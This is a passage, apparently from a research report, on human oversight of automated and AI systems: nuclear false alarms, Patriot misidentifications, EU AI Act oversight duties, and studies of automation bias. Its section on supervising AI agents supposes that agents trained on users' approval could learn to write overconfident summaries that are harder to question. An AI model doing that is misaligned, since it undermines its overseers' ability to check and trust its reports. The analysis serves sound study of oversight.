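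According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers decided within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference's checklist included preparing the Pacific airborne command post for take-off, and that aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

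The cause was a fault in a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. Engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June it produced another false attack report, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

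NORAD then removed missile numbers from the test message, added error checks and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. The chip was the immediate cause, but the message format, a latent condition in Reason's sense, had made an ordinary electronic fault look like a nuclear attack.

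During one of these alarms, according to Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles. He then reported 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he waited for confirmation before calling him. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call, Odom reported that the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980, which matches the time of the June alarm.

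### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer for the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported an American missile launch. The satellites had been accepted for service only nine months earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre, told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system soon reported four more launches and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike".

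Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but observers watching the satellite's pictures saw no missiles. He also expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and prone to false alarms. According to Russia Matters, he also considered the ground radars, which showed nothing. This was weak evidence at first, because the radars could detect missiles only above the horizon.

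Stanislav Petrov told headquarters that the missile warning was a false alarm. No rule limited how long he could think about it, but any delay left his superiors less time. He later put the odds that the warning was real at 50–50, and said he knew he was right only 23 minutes afterwards, when nothing had exploded. Investigators found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

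Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers it very unlikely that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although popular accounts credit him with doing so. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the whole chain of command, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. At most, Soviet leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

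Podvig's argument about the procedure is convincing, but it depends on leaders following that procedure under extreme pressure. The argument also does not make Petrov's decision less admirable. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) notes that the satellites' designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, so it took courage to contradict the computers.

### Always and never

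Governments want nuclear weapons that never fire by mistake and always fire when ordered. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. It resembles the two-reviewer problem, but either kind of failure has much worse consequences.

Suppose each of two independent sensors falsely reports an attack on one day in 100 and would miss 5% of real attacks. If commanders act only when both sensors report an attack on the same day, false alarms fall to one day in 10,000, but they would miss 9.75% of attacks. If they act on a single report, they would miss only 0.25% of attacks but face a false alarm about every 50 days.

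Safeguards on the weapons involve the same trade-off. Under a two-person rule, nobody can launch or handle a nuclear weapon alone. Permissive action links are locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. Both protect against a rogue or mistaken officer, but an enemy could block a valid order by killing one of the two officers or destroying the headquarters that holds the code. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had once set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

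Removing a safeguard to guarantee retaliation risks a mistaken launch. Soviet leaders feared that a first strike would kill them before they could give an order, so engineers built Perimeter, a system that could send launch commands directly to missile silos. Podvig reports that officials discussed making it fully automatic but never operated it that way.

Podvig also describes a fault in the mid-1970s that sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres a false order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed; the others recognised the mistake. Willingness to question an order reduces the risk of an accident, but it might also lead a centre to disregard a real order. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar doubt about the Americans in 1980, asking whether officers busy tracing false data could have handled a real attack that followed it.

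The National Security Archive (2019) describes how American war plans came to include launching missiles before incoming ones could destroy them. Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Launching early protects the missiles from a surprise attack, but it leaves less time to discover that there is no attack. The Soviet plan to absorb the first explosions before responding allowed more time but meant losing many weapons. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch, though Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

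### High reliability or normal accidents?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited backups, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which junior staff can act on what they see. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier, but the nurse in San Francisco did not feel able to prevent an overdose.

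The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Complex systems need staff on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and exact obedience, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both.

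Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the history fitted Perrow's better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan's objections to redundancy also apply here, because the extra radar produced the alarm. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the Berkeley group had never claimed good organisation could rule out accidents.

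The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support parts of both theories. Brown told Carter that the system had caught its errors before they could spread, and Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, judged that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis" and called the November and June failures preventable. Both assessments can be right, because an alarm can frighten the other side without bringing a launch close. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

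NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, which suggests that it had learned something from the false warning of November 1979. GAO thought the new message checks should prevent a repeat of June's error, but in 1985 it reported that false events had not stopped.

Secrecy also kept each side from learning from the other's mistakes. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander who was showing his equipment to a party official ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer reported a Chinese attack to every higher command centre. The Americans made much the same mistake 22 months later. Airlines share such errors through confidential reports, but rival nuclear powers had no such system.

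### What near misses can prove

A near miss shows that a particular failure can happen and that a later barrier stopped it, but not how likely that barrier was to hold. Believers in high reliability can point out that none of the 147 conferences held on possible threats over 18 months led to a missile attack conference. Sagan can reply that the outcome might have been worse if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with one of the alarms.

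The numbers cannot settle this. If each event has the same independent chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of n events without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 147 and p = 2%, that chance is about one in 20. At the rate of events in those 18 months, a 2% risk would mean about two disasters a year on average. For the four threat assessments alone, a p just above 50% would give the same one in 20 chance of no disaster.

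Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without an accidental nuclear war. By the same calculation, this longer record narrows the range, but is still compatible with a constant risk anywhere from close to zero to about 3.8% a year. At 3.8% a year, such a war would be about as likely as not within 18 years.

According to Podvig, Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. Improving warning systems could therefore make each false alarm more dangerous. If a better system gives one false alarm in ten years instead of several a year, officers will have more reason to believe that alarm and less practice in questioning it.

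### Advice to commanders in battle

Officers operating Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq in 2003 had less time than Petrov and more reason to trust their computers. On 23 March an American battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the Patriot software classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, did not have all of its own communications equipment, and received no identification signal from the aircraft. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy jet that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

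The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks on defended areas. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have added about four false targets to the nine real ones. A crew that fired at everything the system labelled a missile would have killed allies, even though most of its targets would have been real missiles.

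Training about AI may help, though a little knowledge may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. The study surveyed members of the public, so the results do not show how trained officers would behave with lives at stake.

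In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. This was a political statement and did not provide for inspections or penalties.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. However, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

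Neither wording specifies how much time or independent information the human must have. The Patriot crew was in control in the sense that it could have chosen not to fire.

### Other global catastrophes

Two recent proposals extend this reasoning beyond nuclear weapons. Day (2024) argues for "human-proof" governance of global catastrophic risks, and Roystang and Davies (2025) propose remedies for biased judgement about them. The two approaches would complement each other. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, for instance, could try to improve its director's estimate of an experiment's risk and also require approval from outsiders with no stake in the result, which would still offer some protection if the director's estimate were wrong.

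It is hard to know whether such measures work, because people correct their judgement by finding out they were wrong, and rare catastrophes give them few chances to do so. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second, so they barely help to decide between the two. If the catastrophe happens, the lesson may come too late to use. Histories are also written by survivors, so they would not include a disaster that killed everyone.

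Institutions can instead study smaller failures and rehearse large ones. Rehearsals need to be realistic, but the alarms of 1978 and 1979 both began when simulated attacks reached live systems. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force built a test centre in Colorado Springs, separate from the computers that would warn of a real attack.

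## European law on human oversight of AI

American and Chinese leaders have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what those people must know or be able to do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

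### What Article 14 requires of providers

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties as they stood after amendments in July 2026. A provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

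The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
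- interrupt the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

The clause on automation bias relies on awareness, which is a weak protection. Doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still followed planted errors, and the word "Verify" on a screen made no difference to students in a simulated cockpit. The power to override also does little to prevent errors of omission, because there is no advice to reject.

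A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with any decision that needs two approvals, this should reduce false matches but miss some true ones. Separate verification guards against one person copying the other, though the same blurred image could still mislead both.

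EU or national lawmakers who consider the two-person rule disproportionate can lift it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. A second check takes time, and officers looking for a dangerous suspect may have little. But these authorities can arrest or deport people, so their false matches can do some of the worst harm.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The deployer must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

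Article 26 sensibly requires overseers to have authority and support as well as competence. The nurse in San Francisco was competent enough to doubt the dose but did not feel she had permission to stop. However, the article does not limit how many cases an overseer may handle in a day, and a well-trained person with two minutes per file may still sign without reading.

### High-risk uses and the new timetable

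A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the list of uses, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Uses in essential services include credit scoring and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits.

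The EU AI Act might not have covered Robodebt, even though Robodebt reclaimed benefits, because the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output. Robodebt's software only performed a division that officials had specified.

A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the decision, for example because it only does preparatory work. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, this exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

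The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

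At the end of 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Some private systems may never have to comply, because the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company could keep using recruitment software released in 2027 for years without meeting the oversight rules.

The amendments also softened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Employers must now take measures to support this understanding, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The separate duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems remains.

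### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, generally with safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene.

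The word "solely" gave organisations a reason to add a person to the process. If a bank clerk made the final decision, the bank could argue that Article 22 did not apply, even if the clerk always followed the score.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have to. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, cites the case as one in which the court linked human intervention to fair decisions.

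It can be hard to tell how strongly a lender draws on a score. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of every 100 people with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score changed few decisions, as did the risk tool in Dane County. A high rate of agreement with the score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that staff are copying it.

Human involvement does not provide the same exemption under the AI Act. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. On this view, an employer cannot avoid the Act's duties by having a manager approve each rejection that its software recommends.

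### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests they cannot. People follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell which is which.

Green's second argument is that if officials and the public believe oversight works, an agency can use it to defend an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". Oversight also shifts blame. For example, a welfare office might buy software that often accuses innocent people of fraud, and require a caseworker to approve each accusation. When an accusation turns out to be false,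 the office can blame the caseworker, who did not choose the software and may have had no means of checking it.

Green proposes that before an agency starts using an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If tests showed that caseworkers caught few false accusations, the agency could not count their sign-off as a safeguard.

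Walter (2023) similarly recommended, while the AI Act was still a draft, using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it combines human oversight with other requirements. Providers must examine their data for bias and design the interface for oversight, and deployers must choose and train the overseers. Human oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after the other measures. This answers part of Green's critique, which applies less well to the Act than to policies that only require a human signature. But Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to measure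 whether the trained overseers catch errors.

European officials have accepted some of his criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that adding human oversight does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

Green's first claim is also too broad if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many miscalculated scores because they could consult the original records. His proposal allows for such cases, since an agency could present these results as evidence.

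The practical objection to his proposal is that good evidence is slow and expensive to gather. The trial in Kenya enrolled more than 9,000 patients and still did not show whether AI Consult improved their outcomes. Strictly requiring proof could keep a useful system out of service while officials working without it go on making errors that nobody has measured. An agency could reasonably begin with a small, reversible trial, but this would be a poor way to introduce a system whose errors could put people in prison.

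### An experiment on discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes to represent doing a job. They also received money that they could keep or partly return, which represented repaying a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The generic model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The fair model left out gender and nationality.

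Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. One group worked without AI, another saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

| Group | Professionals | Effect of gender on their choices |
|---|---|---|
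| No AI | 460 | Favoured women |
| Fair model | 474 | No clear preference |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men |

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the German and Italian professionals still tended to favour their own nationality.

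Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias. Both models influenced them only weakly, and they chose the first applicant about 55% of the time even when the model graded that applicant much higher. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender bias, so discriminatory advice can affect an organisation's decisions even when its staff rely on the advice too little.

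The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. This suggests that the model's bias was added to theirs. The two biases could cancel out only by chance, as they did when a model that favoured men advised someone who favoured women.

The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals never met the applicants, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real hiring. Volunteers interviewed afterwards (13 in all) said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes that people and AI produce together, because testing the software alone would miss bias that its users add.

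### Supervising systems that act

An AI agent carries out a task itself in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, whereas advice has no effect until someone accepts it. Agents can come under the AI Act's high-risk rules if an organisation uses them for a listed purpose, such as sifting job applications, but many others, including most that write software, probably fall outside them.

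Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, and some actions are irreversible, so someone has to supervise the agent while it works. That person is usually the user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them, and asks for approval so often that the user stops paying attention. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at judging it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

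AI agents add a problem that did not arise in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, the next version may write more confident summaries, which are even harder to question.

This position paper relies on existing research and reports no new experiment. Researchers have observed experienced programmers assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Other studies have found that people prefer AI systems that agree with them. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they became worse at supervising AI.

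The claim that supervision itself causes the decline is less certain. Most of the cited research concerns people who let AI do their work, and someone who carefully checks an agent's work may keep or even gain skill. The evidence from colonoscopy was mixed even for doctors who did the examinations themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has measured the whole sequence from tired users to worse agents.

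Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Type of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Design of decisions | The agent acts alone within set limits and asks for approval outside them |
| Monitoring | Managers plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the task without AI |
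| Workload | Overseers take enforced breaks and share long tasks |
| Roles | The person who approves an action does not benefit from its approval |

Most of these ideas come from research on other systems, and no one has tested how they combine to affect the supervision of agents. Recording an answer first, for instance, did not help doctors in the heart-sound study. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without supervising any better.

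Limiting which actions need approval seems especially useful because it reduces the number of requests. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, one of them dangerous, and its overseer has time to examine 30 properly. If the overseer examines the dangerous action, they recognise it 90% of the time. If every action needs approval and the overseer examines 30 at random, the chance of stopping the dangerous one is 15% × 90%, or about 14%. If the agent asks about only 30 actions, and the dangerous one is among them 80% of the time, the chance rises to 80% × 90%, or 72%. The remaining risk depends heavily on how well the developer chose the limits.

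Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent may already have changed something by the time the user looks. Others expect better-trained agents to make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this has not yet been shown, and that training on users' approval cannot be trusted to achieve it if users are not checking the agents' work.

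### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) considers tests ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and that overseers attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether the overseers would press the button when they should. Experiments cost more, so regulators may be tempted to settle for checklists.

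*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper distinguishes three levels of ambition. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails. In error detection, a person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

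A test of error detection has to count the correct decisions that overseers wrongly overturn as well as the errors they catch. Suppose a system decides 10,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. Its overseers correct 60 of the errors but wrongly overturn 80 of the 9,900 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 120. The oversight might still be worthwhile if the errors they correct are much more harmful than the ones they introduce.

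Synergy is uncommon. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. A law that required synergy would therefore rule out many systems, including some that help people do better than they would alone.

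Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight at several levels. A radiologist can correct one report, while a developer looks for patterns across thousands and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Discrimination in particular is hard to detect from single cases. If recruiters choose the man in 55% of pairs where a man and a woman are equally qualified, no single choice looks wrong, and an auditor would need about 800 choices to reliably tell this from an even split.

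Technical standards will probably determine how much testing providers do, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets a published European standard. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard on how providers manage quality and were still developing the rest.

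## What the cases share and where they differ

The European duties of human oversight do not yet apply to anyone, so there are no results to compare with those of the other cases. The table covers the rest.

| Setting | Who or what errs | What the check examines | Is the check independent? | When the result appears | Can anyone reverse the decision? | Reliance on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
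| Airliners | Controllers and pilots | Distance between aircraft | Yes, TCAS uses its own signals | Within a minute | Not after a collision | Too little at Überlingen |
| Hospital prescribing | Doctors | The dose, then whether the tablets match the order | The alert is, the robot and barcode are not | Within hours | Rarely, once the patient has taken the drug | Too little on alerts, too much on the barcode |
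| Kenyan clinics | Clinical officers | The officer's notes | Partly | Days or weeks | Often, at a return visit | Mostly too little |
| Cancer screening | Radiologists and endoscopists | Images | Partly | Up to about two years | Treatment can start later, after lost time | Too much in experiments, unclear in the main trial |
| Bail | Judges | The defendant's record | Partly | Months, or never if the defendant stays in jail | Yes, except for time already spent in jail | Mostly too little |
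| Child protection | Hotline workers and faulty software | County records | Largely | Days to months | Partly | Workers resisted many wrong scores |
| Robodebt | Officials who set the rule | Annual pay against reported earnings | No | Months or years | The money, but not the distress | Too much, by the department |
| Missile warnings | Sensors, computers and operators | Whether other sensors show a launch | Largely | Minutes | Not after a launch | Officers rejected the false alarms |
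| Patriot batteries | Classification software | The software's own label | No | Within minutes | No | Too much |
| Experiments | Advice with planted errors | The case, as far as participants can judge it | Varies | By the end of the study | Yes, nobody comes to harm | Both, more often too much |

These cases are not a fair sample, since many became known because something went wrong. Even so, neither speed nor danger explains whether people trust a computer too much or too little. The Patriot crews made the first mistake and the Tupolev crew over Überlingen made the second, though all of them had about a minute or less and could not undo their actions. Having independent evidence to check the computer against seems to matter more. Officers with a second set of sensors dismissed false missile warnings within minutes, and hotline workers who could read the original records caught many wrong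 scores.

### Recurring failures

Three checks used information from the people whose work they were checking. The hospital's barcode scanner compared the tablets with the doctor's order, Penda's software read the clinical officer's notes, and Australia's Ombudsman relied on explanations from the departments he was investigating.

Such a check can also do harm, because people can take agreement as confirmation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, these participants followed correct advice more often than the others (80.0% against 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). Both verdicts came from the same model,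 and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions.

False alarms outnumber real ones wherever the danger is rare, but people do not always come to ignore them. American officers held about seven missile display conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980, nearly all of them routine, and they could resolve a doubtful warning by checking another sensor. A clinician who receives more than 100 alerts a day cannot investigate each one. The number of warnings each person receives and the effort needed to check one may therefore matter as much as the share that are false.

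In two cases, people reported the danger but the organisations responsible did not act on the warnings. The FAA had warnings about helicopters near Washington, and Australian officials had legal advice and tribunal rulings against income averaging. In the earlier formula for uncorrected errors, the chance of noticing was high but the chance of correction was close to zero. Both organisations would have had to change something of their own, a helicopter route or a savings measure. NORAD corrected its test messages soon after the June 1980 alarms, but doing so did not require anyone to give up a policy.

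Responsibility also tends to fall on people who lack the time or information to act on it. The Zurich controller, the Patriot crew and the nurse in San Francisco all had some formal power to prevent the accidents, but the controller was covering two workstations, the crew had no identification signal, and the nurse had only an order that two colleagues had approved.

### Why people rely too much in one place and too little in another

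*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again, so the researchers could see how often the clinicians changed their minds and whether they were right to.

The results varied widely between tasks. When clinicians reading MRI scans had the wrong answer and received correct advice, they kept their answer about seven times as often as they corrected it. Those reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, kept and corrected wrong answers about equally often. They were also more likely to accept wrong advice, abandoning about three right answers for every ten they kept. Campagner and colleagues regard this as a sign of over-reliance, but even the ECG readers rejected wrong advice more often than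 they followed it.

Confidence may explain part of the difference. Unaided, the MRI readers were right 79% of the time and the ECG readers 56%. Within the MRI study, the less confident clinicians made better use of plain advice than the others. The studies also differed in their images, software and explanations, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of confidence. But the explanation is consistent with *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 clinical studies by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026). About half of the studies that examined expertise found that experts followed AI advice less often than other clinicians, and the rest found no clear pattern. Two studies also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

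Having an answer of one's own also seems to matter. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. But when they disagreed and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, so they kept about two wrong answers for each one they corrected. Campagner and colleagues found almost exactly the same ratio across their four studies.

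In many field cases of too little reliance, people have already made a decision when the advice arrives. The doctor has written the prescription before the alert appears, and the Kenyan officer has usually reached a diagnosis. In the experiments with the most over-reliance, people often had no answer of their own to defend. Students in the simulated cockpit waited for the aid to signal an event, and the radiologists in one mammography experiment saw the AI's rating before giving their own.

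*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 52 clinical studies and found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, so asking people to answer first has a drawback.

Effort and blame can lead people either to follow a system's advice or to override it. In Kenya, obeying a red alert meant extra work, while dismissing it took a click. In San Francisco, accepting the barcode scan took no effort, while questioning it meant interrupting a colleague and perhaps looking foolish. The same person could easily ignore an alert and trust a scan on the same day. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may face blame for a later crime, but if a judge jails a defendant who would not have committed one, nobody can show that the jailing was unnecessary.

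People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI gave participants the correct answers as they went along. Results tended to be better in those studies, especially when the AI also explained its advice. No study had compared the same task with and without this feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the better results. Feedback may also fail if people's choices limit what they see, as in the experiment with the useless drug.

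### What pooled experiments show about people working with AI

A person may do better with AI than without it, yet still do worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to put different tasks on a common scale. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

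The result depended, as noted earlier, on which was better alone, with a gain of 0.46 where it was the person and a loss of 0.54 where it was the AI. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

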